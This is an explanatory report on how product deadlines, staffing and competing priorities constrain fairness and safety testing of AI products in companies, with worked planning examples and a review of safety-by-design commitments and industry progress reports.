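# Fairness and safety work under product deadlines: how time, engineering capacity and competing priorities limit it, and what helps

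## How AI products are shipped and what responsibility work requires

Responsibility work means finding, preventing and repairing harms from an AI product, including unfair treatment of groups of people. Researchers usually call it responsible AI, or RAI. For example, it includes checking whether a speech recogniser makes more errors with some accents than with others, and changing the recogniser if it does. Companies mostly do this work in-house while they are also building new features, often with the same engineers, so how much of it they do depends on how they plan and ship products.

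### How a product team works

A product team of engineers, designers and a product manager builds and owns a product. *Product and delivery*, a British government careers guide from Civil Service Careers, describes the product manager as the person who decides what a product should do and why, and what the team works on next. In practice, the product manager keeps a roadmap, the ordered list of work the team has committed to for the coming months, and defends it against requests for other work.

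The team works through the roadmap in release cycles, which run from planning a version of the product to shipping it and often last between two weeks and three months. For a new product, the first goal is usually a minimum viable product, the smallest version that real users can use and the team can learn from. The Scottish Government's *Product Manager* lists overseeing this version, and its move into live service, among the product manager's tasks. A minimum viable product leaves things out by design, and a comparison of error rates between groups is easy to leave out because most users will never notice that it is missing.

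Many companies hold a launch review before release, in which managers and specialists such as lawyers or security engineers examine the new version and decide whether it can ship. A release gate is a stricter check that a product must pass, or be formally exempted from, before it ships. A launch review works as a gate for responsibility work only if at least one reviewer can hold the product back because of a harm.

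*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with people who work on AI ethics in technology companies. In their account, company leaders set launch dates, partly to beat investors' expectations, and product managers then find the time and people to meet them. Each team has quarterly goals, which usually serve the main number by which the company judges the product, such as monthly users or revenue. Many companies call this number the North Star metric. Promotions depend on it and on launching on time. Companies also reorganise their teams often, in the spirit of Agile development, a way of managing software projects that favours small tasks, fast releases and frequent changes of direction. One intern's team had three bosses in three months.

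AI products go through the same cycles with some extra steps. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) maps them for recommender systems, which choose the posts, goods or videos that a user sees. Engineers first obtain data, and a legal team reviews their request for it. They then build a model, check it offline, release it to users, watch how it does, and go back to change the data or the model. All the engineers in the study spent more than half of their working time building and checking models. Because the cycle has no natural end, the model in use six months after the first launch may no longer be the one the team tested for harms.

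### The steps of responsibility work

Responsibility work has a fairly standard order: scope, test, report, repair, retest and monitor. *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from an interview with a member of a team whose image captioner often labelled pictures of female doctors as nurses.

Scoping means deciding which harms to look for, in which uses of the product and for which groups of people. To do this, the captioner team discussed what might go wrong, then tried to build a test set of pictures that would reveal it. At the companies Yan and colleagues studied, engineers began with hunches from earlier projects, while the legal team told them which personal attributes they could not use in the model.

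Next comes a harm test, which is any structured check for harm. One common kind is disaggregated evaluation, in which a team measures the system's performance separately for each group and compares the results. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 pictures of doctors, 900 of men and 100 of women, and the captioner correctly captions 97% of the pictures of men and 70% of those of women. It then has 873 plus 70 correct captions, or 94.3% overall. A team that looks only at the overall figure will think the product works well. Another kind of test is red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system produce harmful behaviour. It suits chatbots and other generative systems, which have too many possible outputs to list in advance.

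A test that goes badly produces a finding, which is a specific fault or risk. Someone has to write it up so that an engineer can reproduce it, and take it to a person who can change the team's plans. The team can then make a quick fix or a much larger root-cause fix. A quick fix hides or blocks the harmful output. For instance, the captioner team could stop the product from using the word "nurse" at all. A root-cause fix changes the data, model or design that produces the fault. The captioner team traced its problem to an imbalance in the training data, so a root-cause fix would mean collecting more pictures and retraining the model.

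Retesting repeats the original test on the changed product and checks that the repair has not made something else worse. Monitoring continues after release, using live data and users' complaints. Much of the testing for recommender systems can only happen at this stage, because what the system shows depends on how people respond, which engineers cannot fully predict.

Larger companies often have a team dedicated to responsibility work. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) reports that such staff measure harms, advise on how to reduce them, maintain tools, audit products internally and carry out red teaming. They can therefore do most of the testing and reporting, and help with the scoping. They usually cannot do the repair, because the code and the model belong to the product team. "We had no actual responsibility for any product," one of them told Ahlawat and colleagues.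 The product manager decides whether a repair goes on the roadmap and what it takes priority over. Companies without a responsibility team leave every step to the product team, or to whichever of its members cares enough to do it.

### Time, people and priority

Accounts of this work often describe three obstacles: too little time before a deadline, too few people with the right skills, and other work that managers rank higher. These are easy to confuse because any of them can leave a test undone, but they need different remedies.

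Time is the obstacle when a team wants to run a test and has someone who can run it, but cannot finish before launch. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the people who build AI in companies, found many reports of this. Responsibility staff often have to work within schedules that model developers or feature teams set, and some said they had time for only a surface-level check for bias when they could have gone deeper. A later launch date, an earlier start or a faster test would help them.

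Deng and colleagues report that responsibility work lacks both staff and expertise. Responsibility teams are severely understaffed, and companies assign software engineers and data scientists to core model development first. More than 120 of the papers in the review found that people assigned to responsibility work often lack the expertise for it. In one of these papers, many practitioners applied every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant. More time before launch would not have helped them much unless they had spent it learning.

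Low priority is a different problem, because the team could run the test but works on something else. More time does not fix this. If features rank above harm tests and the launch slips by three weeks, the team has three more weeks for features. A shortage of time did not seem to be the problem for the engineers whom Yan and colleagues interviewed. They all spent 10% or less of their time on fairness, yet most were neutral about having more time for it, and one explained that other metrics mattered more to the organisation.

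Time, engineering capacity and competing priorities also affect one another. A manager who ranks harm tests low will assign few engineers to them and schedule them last, and the engineers will then truthfully say they ran out of time. Deng and colleagues found this pattern even among mid-level and senior leaders in responsibility work, who often put new hires into product and model development instead. So "we had no time" is a weak diagnosis on its own. It is more informative to ask what the team did the last time a date slipped or a new engineer joined.

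Staff at startups often recognise that bias checks matter, but the company is trying to survive and has no separate team to do them. The checks may get low priority simply because the company lacks money, and a founder who gave them higher priority might still have nobody to do them.

### What researchers have studied, and how

Holstein and colleagues conducted the first systematic study of fairness work on commercial product teams, interviewing 35 people from 25 teams at ten companies and then surveying 267 practitioners. Only 21% of survey respondents said their team prioritised fairness "a lot" or "a great deal", and 36% said "not at all". The researchers had sought out interviewees from teams that had received bad press over bias, and warned that these interviewees may have been unusually motivated to fix it.

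The literature has since grown quickly, from two papers in 2019 to 49 in 2024. Deng and colleagues collected 161 peer-reviewed studies from 2019 to August 2025. They started with 45 papers that they already knew, searched several databases, and followed citations in both directions until no new papers turned up. To qualify, a study had to gather evidence from people who work on AI in industry; a paper that only proposed a tool did not count. Interviews dominate:

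| Method | Papers | Average number of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 106 | 27 |
| Surveys | 28 | 201 |
| Workshops | 26 | 12 |
| Controlled experiments | 2 | not given |

Some papers used more than one method. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people work and asks them about what they are doing. The shortage of experiments matters most for remedies, because researchers have asked many people what would help but have very rarely tested a remedy by comparing teams that were given it with teams that were not.

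In the review's most consistent result, more than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies often rank responsibility work below other AI development. The count includes any paper that mentions the problem, so it does not follow that three in four companies behave this way. The reviewers are also insiders, since all nine had published studies of the kind they were collecting and five work at Microsoft Research. Still, the complaint appears from the earliest papers to the latest and across many research groups, so it very likely has some basis.

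There has also been progress. In the earlier studies, many participants had never tested a product for fairness, and those who had were often reacting to a public incident or following their own conscience. One paper describes developers finding possible biases "by happenstance". In studies since 2023, many practitioners describe established testing procedures, and some call the testing habitual. Companies have created dedicated posts for engineers, designers and policy analysts, and a few consider documentation of model evaluations when they judge an employee's performance. Awareness has grown too. The best evidence comes from Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023 and found that they saw a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Most other comparisons over time are between different groups of people.

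The shortages have continued despite these gains. A company can hire its first fairness engineers and still give them more products than they can test. In papers from 2024 and 2025, practitioners still report that responsibility work has far fewer staff than core AI development, and many papers link the shortage to burnout. In finance, human resources and health care, where privacy and anti-discrimination law already applies, companies often formally require fairness testing but rarely assign anyone with the expertise to do it.

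Most of the 161 papers concern predictive systems, which score or classify, and Deng and colleagues say it is unclear how far the findings apply to generative AI. They also identify the leading AI companies as a gap in the research. In a study published after their cut-off, *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and de Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners in 23 countries, far more countries than most earlier studies covered.

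Four interview studies are especially useful for detail on how the steps work in practice. Two were discussed above, in the account of product teams and recommender systems, and Ahlawat and colleagues add the view from responsibility teams. For the fourth, *Pragmatic Fairness*, Smith, Madaio and colleagues (2025) asked experts how they evaluate fairness under business constraints and how they would improve the process.

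| Study | Who took part | Number | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | Mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies; four worked in machine learning without that focus | 25 | Published 2023; about 40 hours of observation at talks and other events in 2022 |
| Ahlawat and colleagues | US professionals working on AI ethics at eight companies, some of them contractors or volunteers | 26 | February to July 2023 |
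| Smith and colleagues | Experts on fairness or recommender systems, 11 from industry and 10 from universities | 21 | Published June 2025 |
| Yan and colleagues | Engineers and researchers who build recommender systems at seven large companies | 11 | Three weeks in 2022; published 2025 |

All four studies rely on self-reports from non-random samples. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, and many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Recruitment for the study of 21 experts began with personal contacts, as Smith (2025) explains in *Measuring the Immeasurable*, the dissertation that includes the study. Yan and colleagues spoke only to technical staff, so their account of friction with fairness teams reflects only the technical side.

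Interviews like these are good evidence that a problem exists somewhere, and they are probably the best way to learn how a product manager or an engineer reasons about it, but they don't show how common it is. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own findings, and their figure of 10% or less of working time comes from engineers' estimates rather than time records. Self-reports are even weaker evidence of whether a remedy worked, because the person describing the result is often the person who pushed for the remedy.

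They can also be wrong about the product itself. A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, and that such problems rarely surfaced because the company was "well-managed". By then, academics had publicly criticised the company, including his part of it, several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

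## Planning the time and people for a release

The engineers who build features are also needed to test for harms and fix them, so the release plan has to include hours for both. If a product manager schedules features for the whole release cycle and leaves fairness and safety work for whatever time remains, there is usually little left, because features often overrun.

### How much time the work gets

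The most specific figure comes from Yan and colleagues, who interviewed 11 engineers and found that all of them spent 10% or less of their working time on fairness. Some may have spent almost none. The engineers worked for companies with more than a billion customers a year and a dedicated fairness team. All 11 regarded fairness as an explicit requirement of their job, but their employers had not given them enough time for it.

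One engineer said the harms at a previous employer had not been bad enough to justify more time: "We don't have the incentive to invest half of our time". Engineers were also on call for live models, and they put keeping those models running ahead of fairness repairs. If the fairness team asked them to remove one input from a model, they would normally just do it, but a larger request needed "another broader discussion", and by then their time was usually already scheduled for other work.

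The engineers also spent part of the 10% rebuilding old work. In a typical project they wrote more than five new fairness metrics, and half of them had trouble reusing earlier metrics because colleagues hadn't documented the code. Documenting metrics may be the easiest way to do more testing in the same hours.

Boufaied and colleagues asked 26 practitioners how they balance fairness against deadlines, performance and features. The researchers report that most left fairness out of the decision, but they identify only ten who did. One practitioner ships on time and tells the supervisor or customer which fairness problems remain. A few put fairness first and would extend the deadline for it, but they include a professor and a machine learning researcher, who may face softer deadlines than a product team.

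A data science manager in the same study described a partial remedy in which the team added fairness to its templates for planning sprints, which are short release cycles, so it came up whenever they sorted their task list. Yet the manager said fairness would lose priority "unless fairness was explicitly framed as a product requirement", and Boufaied and colleagues count this manager among those who put deadlines first. Including fairness in planning templates prompts discussion but doesn't reserve time for the work.

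The order of the work also matters, because whatever comes last in the plan loses time when earlier work runs late. For *Navigating Fairness* (2024), Pant, Hoda and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners, 13 of them in Australia. One said that people in his industry get a model working first and look at bias later, because every project has a deadline and unhappy clients could hire someone else. Another said that on a short project the team might never discover the bias in its data.

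### A worked example

Whether 10% is enough depends on how much time the work takes. A hypothetical team of eight engineers has 240 person-days in a six-week release cycle, and 10% of that is 24 person-days.

| Task | Person-days | Left of the 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope the harm test | 3 | 21 |
| Obtain test data | 10 | 11 |
| Run the test and analyse the results | 7 | 4 |
| Make a root-cause fix and retest | 20 | 16 short |

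The team can find the fault but has four days left to repair it. That might be enough for a quick fix, such as blocking a word, so a small time allowance pushes engineers towards quick fixes even if they would all prefer to retrain the model. Finding and repairing one fault takes 40 person-days, or a sixth of the cycle, and a second fault would add to that.

The work also has to fit within the six-week cycle. One engineer working alone would need eight weeks for those 40 person-days. Sharing the allowance equally among the eight engineers would give each of them three days, or half a day a week, which is too little for most people to learn what a fairness metric means and apply it. Two engineers working on it full time could finish in about four weeks, provided the test data arrives when they need it.

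The team can stretch its 24 days in several ways:

| Arrangement | Cost to the product team | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It does everything in one cycle | 40 | 16 days short |
| It reuses test data from an earlier cycle | 30 | 6 days short |
| A responsibility team does the whole test | 20 | Fits, with 4 days to spare |
| It tests in this cycle and repairs in the next | 20, then 20 | Fits, but the fault ships or the release waits |

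Reusing data helps less than one might expect because the repair still takes the longest. Having a responsibility team do the testing helps more, because the product team can then spend its own time on the repair.

### Reserved time or case-by-case requests

A product manager can reserve capacity for responsibility work before planning any features, or handle each request as it arrives. Reserving capacity visibly reduces feature work. In the example, the manager would give up a sixth of the team's feature work every six weeks, even in cycles when the test finds nothing and half of the reserved time goes unused. The team could spend those 20 person-days on documentation or on test data for the next cycle, but a manager under pressure will want them back for feature work.

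A company that handles fairness and safety work through case-by-case requests sets aside no time for it in advance, so each request has to displace a feature that the product team has already promised. Many of the responsibility staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed relied on such requests, and they described spending a lot of time looking for product teams that would work with them. The teams that agreed were often those where somebody cared about fairness and had time to answer questions. The company will therefore tend to test the products of its most willing teams, which may not be its riskiest products.

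Some of these staff tried to make the arrangement firmer. They assigned a contact person to each product team, wrote working agreements, or set joint key performance indicators, which are targets that both teams have to meet. They said cooperation became more consistent, though their own reports are the only evidence for this. A joint target probably helps the most, because a missed harm test then counts against the product team as well.

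### Different planning periods

Product teams in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues set goals for periods of two weeks to three months. Responsibility teams wanted to plan much further ahead so that they could anticipate problems and build the capacity to handle them. A test set that takes five months to build, for example, would give a product manager nothing to report at the end of this quarter, and if the work were postponed, the same would be true next quarter. Staff said that work that fell outside the product team's formal goals or took a long time tended to lose priority repeatedly.

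Teams can split a job that is too long for one release cycle into pieces that each produce something within a cycle. For example, they could write the scope in the first cycle, build half of the test data in the second, and make a first comparison between groups in the third. The product team can then list each piece as a separate goal. This is slower than doing the work in one go, and it fails if the team drops the third piece after finishing the first two.

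Responsibility teams also need to know when the product will ship. A product manager told Ahlawat and colleagues that the manager's team tried to keep track of other teams' launch plans, but some release dates stayed secret. A responsibility team that knows the date can work out when to start testing. If the test takes two weeks and the repair another two, the test has to start at least four weeks before launch. A team that learns the date three weeks ahead can still test but will probably not finish a repair. Companies already tend to bring responsibility teams in late, and secrecy adds to the problem. They may have commercial reasons to keep a launch date secret, but they already share it with the engineers who have to meet it and could also tell two or three people on the responsibility team.

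Even teams with plenty of notice can misjudge how much time and how many people they need. Deng and colleagues describe workshop studies in which product managers and user researchers tried to draw up roadmaps for fairness testing and found that they had often underestimated the resources it would take. The best guide to the time needed is probably how long the last harm test took, if someone recorded it.

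### Who does the work

A company can gather its specialists in one central team, place them inside product teams, or rely on volunteers who do the work alongside their ordinary jobs. None of these studies compares how many harms each arrangement found or repaired, but the interviews give a fair idea of each one's drawbacks.

A central team can build a test once and use it on many products. Ahlawat and colleagues describe a central team that had turned its measurements into a shared internal service, so that product teams did not each have to build their own. It planned to start with 20 high-priority products and later extend the work to every team in the company. If a harm test takes 20 person-days, as in the example, then 20 products need 400 person-days per six-week cycle, the full-time work of about 14 people. Shared tools and data that halved the work per test would reduce this to about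 seven people.

Few responsibility teams seem to have staff on that scale. Deng and colleagues found that, besides engineers, these teams lack designers, people who work with users, and policy specialists, who would do much of the scoping. At several companies, machine learning engineers and research scientists on central teams also spent part of their week building relationships with product teams, outside their formal duties, because there were not enough managers to do it.

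Embedded specialists spend less time on this because they hear about plans as colleagues make them. A full-time specialist has 30 person-days in a six-week cycle, enough for the harm test in the example and ten days towards the repair. But 20 products would need 20 specialists, compared with 14 people in a central team. A product manager can also easily move a specialist who reports to them onto a late feature. An applied scientist told Ahlawat and colleagues about several trial placements of this kind. They all differed in structure, resources and the stage of development at which they started, so the company would have had trouble learning which version worked.

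Companies depend on volunteers for some of this work, but volunteers have limited time. Five of the 26 people in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues were contractors or volunteers, and one of the five had informally taken over some of the work of a senior colleague whom the company had laid off. A volunteer who can spare half a day a week has three days in a six-week cycle, which in the example covers only the scoping. Earlier research that Yan and colleagues discuss found that people who do this kind of work on top of a full-time job get little recognition and face unreasonable expectations.

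Volunteers and local champions may also have trouble persuading anyone else. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) followed governance champions and project teams at a technology organisation for part of 2023. The researchers had planned to improve its templates and checklists, but found that the more pressing problem was disconnect and resistance among the practitioners who were supposed to use them. This was a single organisation, but it suggests that a company should not count its champions as capacity unless the people around them also have time for the work.

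### Who pays for test data

Test data accounts for half the work of the harm test in the example, and it often costs money too. One practitioner in the study by Pant and colleagues said the question was whether to buy the data at all: "It's money." Responsibility staff often have to work within budgets set by model developers or feature teams. If a product manager pays for a data set out of the feature budget, the team can build fewer features, and the test may well find a problem that delays the launch.

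Some companies pay for costly fairness work, such as new data sets, from a central budget. Staff at several companies told Ahlawat and colleagues that their teams could afford such projects because a particular senior leader backed them. The work is therefore at risk if that leader moves on or yearly funding falls. An engineer in the study by Boufaied and colleagues worked with an in-house team that creates and labels data, because the existing data had too few women and too few people with dark skin. Central funding makes most sense for data that several products can use, such as recordings of many accents. Otherwise the first team to need the data pays the full cost and later teams get it free, so each team has a reason to wait for another to pay.

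A release plan also needs to allow for outside experts. Two of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed describe failed attempts to bring specialists such as clinicians into model evaluation. The internal responsibility teams were keen, but the attempts failed because the timetables did not match and there was too little money to recruit the specialists. If a test needs a doctor's judgment, the plan should include the doctor's fee and the weeks it takes to find one.

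Artificial data can be cheaper, but it has its own faults. A practitioner told Pant and colleagues about a project that added artificial pictures to its photographs of people. The artificial pictures did not match the real photographs closely enough, and the model learned to tell them apart.

### Why start-ups fare worse

Deng and colleagues found that start-ups have more trouble getting support for responsibility work than large technology companies do. Start-ups are under pressure to survive, and they also have fewer people, while a harm test takes almost as much work at a small company as at a large one. Three engineers have 90 person-days in a six-week cycle, and 10% of that is nine, less than half of what the example test needs. Testing and repairing one fault would take 44% of their time.

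One practitioner told Pant and colleagues that small companies can't get data sets like those used to train large language models. Another said their employer had none of the specialised chips needed for large models because they were too expensive. A third wanted someone other than the person who trained a model to write the code that evaluates it, a sensible precaution against bias, but said that companies usually can't afford this.

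Large companies do not necessarily give engineers much time for fairness work, and the engineers who spent 10% or less of their time on it all worked for very large ones. Large companies do have specialists, money for data and many products over which to spread the cost. A start-up would probably do best to pick one serious harm, use a public data set if a suitable one exists, and spend most of its few days fixing that harm.

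### What AI coding tools change

AI coding tools could ease the shortage or make it worse. If engineers write features faster, a team could use the time saved to test for harms. It could also ship more changes without adding staff to check whether any of them might alter how the product treats some group of people. None of the studies here measured hours of responsibility work before and after a team adopted the tools. The evidence comes from related tasks, mainly code review, in which one engineer reads another's proposed change before it is added to the product.

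AI coding assistants seem to save some time. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), 69% of participants felt that they spent less time overall on six development tasks, and 82% felt this about writing code. The average answers indicated a saving on every task except reviewing. A developer in *Beyond the Commit* (2026) described aiming to finish a five-day task in three days and spend the other two testing. Fairness and safety work needs saved time to be set aside in this way, but this was one developer's target, and the time was for ordinary software testing.

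The best evidence on where the saved time goes comes from company records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of code changes each engineer got into the product per month. The company roughly reached it in the tenth month. Total changes rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check.

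| Share of code changes with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Engineers mostly spent the extra capacity on what the target counted. The researchers estimated that features per developer grew 2.1 times and bug fixes 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all changes. Maintenance, which includes tests and documentation, grew only at the overall rate, so the tools neither reduced nor increased testing's share of the work. The data come from one company with unlimited tool budgets, and a company that set a target for harm tests might see different results.

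Quality did not drop suddenly. The share of changes that engineers later undid stayed about the same. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) cites a large study in which problems in AI-written code accumulated, but also an experiment with 151 developers that found no significant difference in how easy the code was to maintain. These measures would miss most fairness and safety harms, because engineers undo a change when something breaks, and a speech recogniser that gets worse for one accent does not look broken until someone compares results across accents.

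The extra checking can also fall on the people who are hardest to replace. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) found that after the coding assistant GitHub Copilot arrived in open-source projects, core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and produced 19% less of their own. Fairness specialists are at least as scarce, so they may also end up reviewing more and doing less of their own work.

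Using AI to check code has not clearly solved this problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. Those who used AI to review code did not report less difficulty in keeping up, though they may have turned to it because they had more to review. Of those who answered the question, 71% said their own reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent. Checking for possible harm to users would fit well with these concerns, if companies asked reviewers to do it. The kinds of remedy that developers rated most helpful were more support and resources for review from employers, and more checking by developers before they submit a change.

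At companies that reward output, the tools therefore probably create more checking work than they save, unless a manager reserves the saved time for fairness and safety work before it goes to features. In the example, saving 10% of the team's time would add 24 person-days to the 24 already available, and the total of 48 would be enough to find and repair one fault. If the tools only halved the time needed to run the test and make the repair, the job would still take 26.5 person-days, slightly more than the original 24, because people would still have to decide what to test and obtain data about the right groups.

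### Signs that a plan will fail

Nobody has tested these signs as predictors. They follow from the studies and arithmetic above. A reviewer can check most of them in an hour with the roadmap and the previous cycle's records.

- The plan has a date for the harm test and no engineer-days after it for repairs.
- The work has a line in a template or checklist but no number of days and no name beside it.
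- The person named is a volunteer whose manager has not taken anything else off their list.
- Nobody has agreed to pay for the test data, or it will arrive after the team stops making changes for the release.
- The responsibility team does not know the release date.
- The same task has moved from one cycle's plan to the next at least twice.
- The team expects to ship many more changes than last time, perhaps because of AI tools, and has planned the same number of days for checking them.

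## Starting harm prevention at the design stage

Even a team with enough time for responsibility work can do it too late. Engineers who notice a likely harm while deciding what to build can design the product to avoid it, but two weeks before launch they may only have time for a small fix, such as blocking a word or two.

### How late responsibility teams arrive

At the large companies that Yan and colleagues studied, engineers usually first heard from the fairness team after they had shipped a model for testing on real users. The legal team joined at the start, when engineers asked for data, and the engineers appreciated this. One engineer said it would be easier to work closely with the fairness team if it joined earlier too.

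Joining late also made the fairness team's advice worse. One engineer complained that the team gave feedback on out-of-date designs, and another said it asked about abbreviations that the project's documents already explained. Some engineers agreed with the advice but could not follow it because the problem lay deep in the model. They were also wary of trying published bias-reduction methods on a live system, where one said a large drop in performance would be "a disaster".

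Timing probably only partly explains why the legal team had more influence. Its guidelines were clear, and when it said no, engineers knew why. But most engineers could choose whether to follow the fairness team's feedback. A fairness team that joined on the first day with vague guidelines and no authority might still have little effect.

The ethics staff in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* also said that product teams often consulted them late, after training a model and shortly before releasing it. This led to a scramble to change course, if a change was still feasible. Consultations went better when a product was still only an idea, because the staff's suggestions could shape it. One staff member thought that early contact would prevent most of the product teams' irritation, and wondered why they came so late. A likely reason is that product managers who expect a review to cause delay put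 it off, which makes the delay worse.

Neither study compared the work required for late and early repairs. Teams that ask for advice at the idea stage may also be the ones that care most about it, so their consultations might go well at any time. But the basic argument for starting early doesn't depend on the interviews, because a team that changes its data after training has to train and test the model again.

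Some companies have begun working on harm prevention earlier. Deng and colleagues found several studies from 2024 and 2025 in which AI teams looked for bias in training data, and for possible effects on marginalised groups, while they were still defining the problem. But most tools still focus on a finished model's output, and companies usually ask for users' views only after settling the main features.

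### Which options close

The image captioner often labelled female doctors as nurses. The table shows how its team's choices might have narrowed, depending on when someone noticed the problem.

| When the team notices | What is still cheap | What has become expensive |
|---|---|---|
| While deciding what to build | Leaving occupations out of captions, or not using AI for them | Nothing yet |
| After collecting the data | Adding pictures of female doctors before training | Dropping occupations, if the team has promised them |
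| After training the model | Blocking the word "nurse" | Changing the data or model, because the team must retrain and retest |
| After launch | Blocking the word | Retraining a model that people already rely on |

Dropping a feature is usually the first option to become difficult as development proceeds. Several ethics staff in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* mentioned a case where the answer was not to use AI for a feature. Dropping a feature at the start wastes almost no work. Six months later, engineers have built it, a manager has promised it to customers, and the team's quarterly goals may depend on it. The company can still drop it, even after launch, but somebody has to admit that the work was wasted.

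The data becomes hard to change next, and then the model. Filtering the output stays easy until the end, which is one reason problems found late tend to get quick fixes. The captioner team could block "nurse" in an afternoon, but the product then couldn't describe actual nurses.

### Safety by design

Safety by design means looking for harms and reducing them from the first design decisions. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, began developing its version in 2018. In *Safety by Design Principles* (2019), it said it wanted companies to consider user safety during development, instead of adding protections after users had been harmed. It consulted large technology companies, start-ups, charities, parents and young people.

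Computer security has an older version of the same idea. Since 2004 Microsoft has required its product teams to follow its Security Development Lifecycle, in which engineers look for ways to attack a product while designing it, and reviewers check its security before release. Safety by design also covers harms that involve no break-in, such as an adult using a game's chat to contact a child. *Safety by Design*, from the regulator eSafety, describes user safety as a third pillar of product development, beside privacy and security.

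eSafety has three principles: companies should not leave the burden of safety to users, users should have control over their own safety, and companies should be open about how they enforce their rules. Each principle comes with a list of steps. Two American organisations, Thorn, which builds technology against child sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human, which works on responsible technology, have written a narrower set of principles for generative AI. They set these out by stage in an announcement by Thorn (2024). eSafety doesn't divide its steps by stage, so their placement here is approximate.

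| Stage | What eSafety asks for | What Thorn and All Tech Is Human ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Make named people accountable for user safety; write a risk and impact assessment; choose the safest settings as defaults | No separate stage, but companies should anticipate threats and design safeguards against them |
| Development | Build ways to report, escalate and remove harmful content | Remove child abuse material from training data; test the model repeatedly and use the results in training; make AI-generated content identifiable |
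| Release | Check every feature and reduce its risks to users before the public gets it | Assess models before hosting them, for example by red teaming; let users report problems; publish safety information for developers |
| Maintenance | Publish a yearly assessment of reported abuse; keep policies up to date | Remove abusive models and services from platforms and search results; keep safeguards working as misuse changes |

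Some of these steps are easy to check, such as naming a responsible person or writing an impact assessment before release. It is much harder to show that a company has reduced the risks for every kind of user, because nobody has a complete list of the risks.

eSafety has also offered companies a way to assess themselves. As described in eSafety's *Assessment tools* in December 2024, a start-up answers questions in two modules and a larger company in six, each lasting 45 to 90 minutes. The larger version therefore takes 4.5 to 9 hours. If four people sit through all of it, the cost is at most 36 working hours, or four and a half person-days, much less than the 20 person-days for the harm test in the planning example. It is also much less informative, since it asks about a company's policies and processes and doesn't measure what its product does.

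eSafety did not record which company gave which answers, and it deleted all details after 90 days. This probably encouraged honest answers, but it also prevented eSafety from using them to find out whether companies that completed the assessment later had fewer harms. eSafety's *Safety by Design FAQ*, updated in November 2026, directs companies to a set of "foundations" and industry guides. According to eSafety's *Safety by Design foundations*, the six foundations cover a company's culture, policies, features and design, and the guides deal with particular harms, such as violence against women.

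### What AI companies have reported doing

Ten companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to the Thorn principles in April 2024. Invoke, which makes image-generation software, joined in July. Some of the companies had helped write the paper that sets out the principles. All of them promised to publish their progress.

Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommended that every company report every three months, according to *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2025). Only three of the smaller companies, Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic, agreed, and the rest report once a year. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), the first annual report, covers April 2024 to April 2025. Companies could answer a survey, refer to reports they had already published, or do both, and Thorn did not check the information they gave.

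Cleaning the training data is the earliest step that the companies committed to, and their accounts of it differ a lot:

| Company | What it reported about training data |
|---|---|
| Google | It filters data at several stages. In 2025 it found child abuse material in data before training and reported it to the US clearinghouse for such cases |
| Meta | It filters research data, unless people have reviewed all of it or the source platform appears to have standard safeguards |
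| Mistral AI | It removes all nudity from image data and says it has audited 100% of its datasets |
| Anthropic | It was setting up a check against known abuse images and had begun to filter sexual content from images collected from the web |
| Metaphysic | It uses only data from film studios, has people review every item, and has found no abuse material |
| Civitai and Invoke | They train no models of their own and have no training data to clean |

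Google's account is the best argument here for starting early. The company found illegal material before training the model. Deleting the files after training would not have removed what the model had learned from them.

The other accounts are harder to judge. Anthropic was still setting up its check for known abuse images about a year after making its commitment, although it said it had not trained or released any model that produces images, video or audio in that period. Meta relies partly on a source platform's public statements about its own safeguards when deciding whether to trust it. Outsiders can learn little from Mistral AI's figure of 100%, because the company did not disclose how well its filters work. Metaphysic reported that its detector of sexual content is about 95% accurate and that its tools for estimating age perform worse. At 95% accuracy, a detector misjudges about 50,000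 of every million pictures, so the company has good reason to have people look at the data as well.

Even if all abuse material is removed from its training data, an image model can still learn to generate it by combining adult sexual content with ordinary pictures of children. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping one of the two out of the training data, but they have to decide this before training. A company that discovers the problem later must retrain the model or rely on filters. If it has already released the model for public download, it can't recall the copies.

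Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a summary of the first year, reports hundreds of thousands of blocked attempts to generate harmful content, and hundreds of abusive models that companies removed from their platforms. Thorn takes these results as proof that safety by design is effective "when implemented with intention and rigor". They are good evidence that companies acted, but they don't show that fewer children were harmed. The number of blocked attempts rises if filters improve or if more people try to misuse the models, and Thorn gives no figure for the attempts that succeeded. Blocking a request is also a safeguard on a finished product, so the count is little evidence of whether early design work helped.

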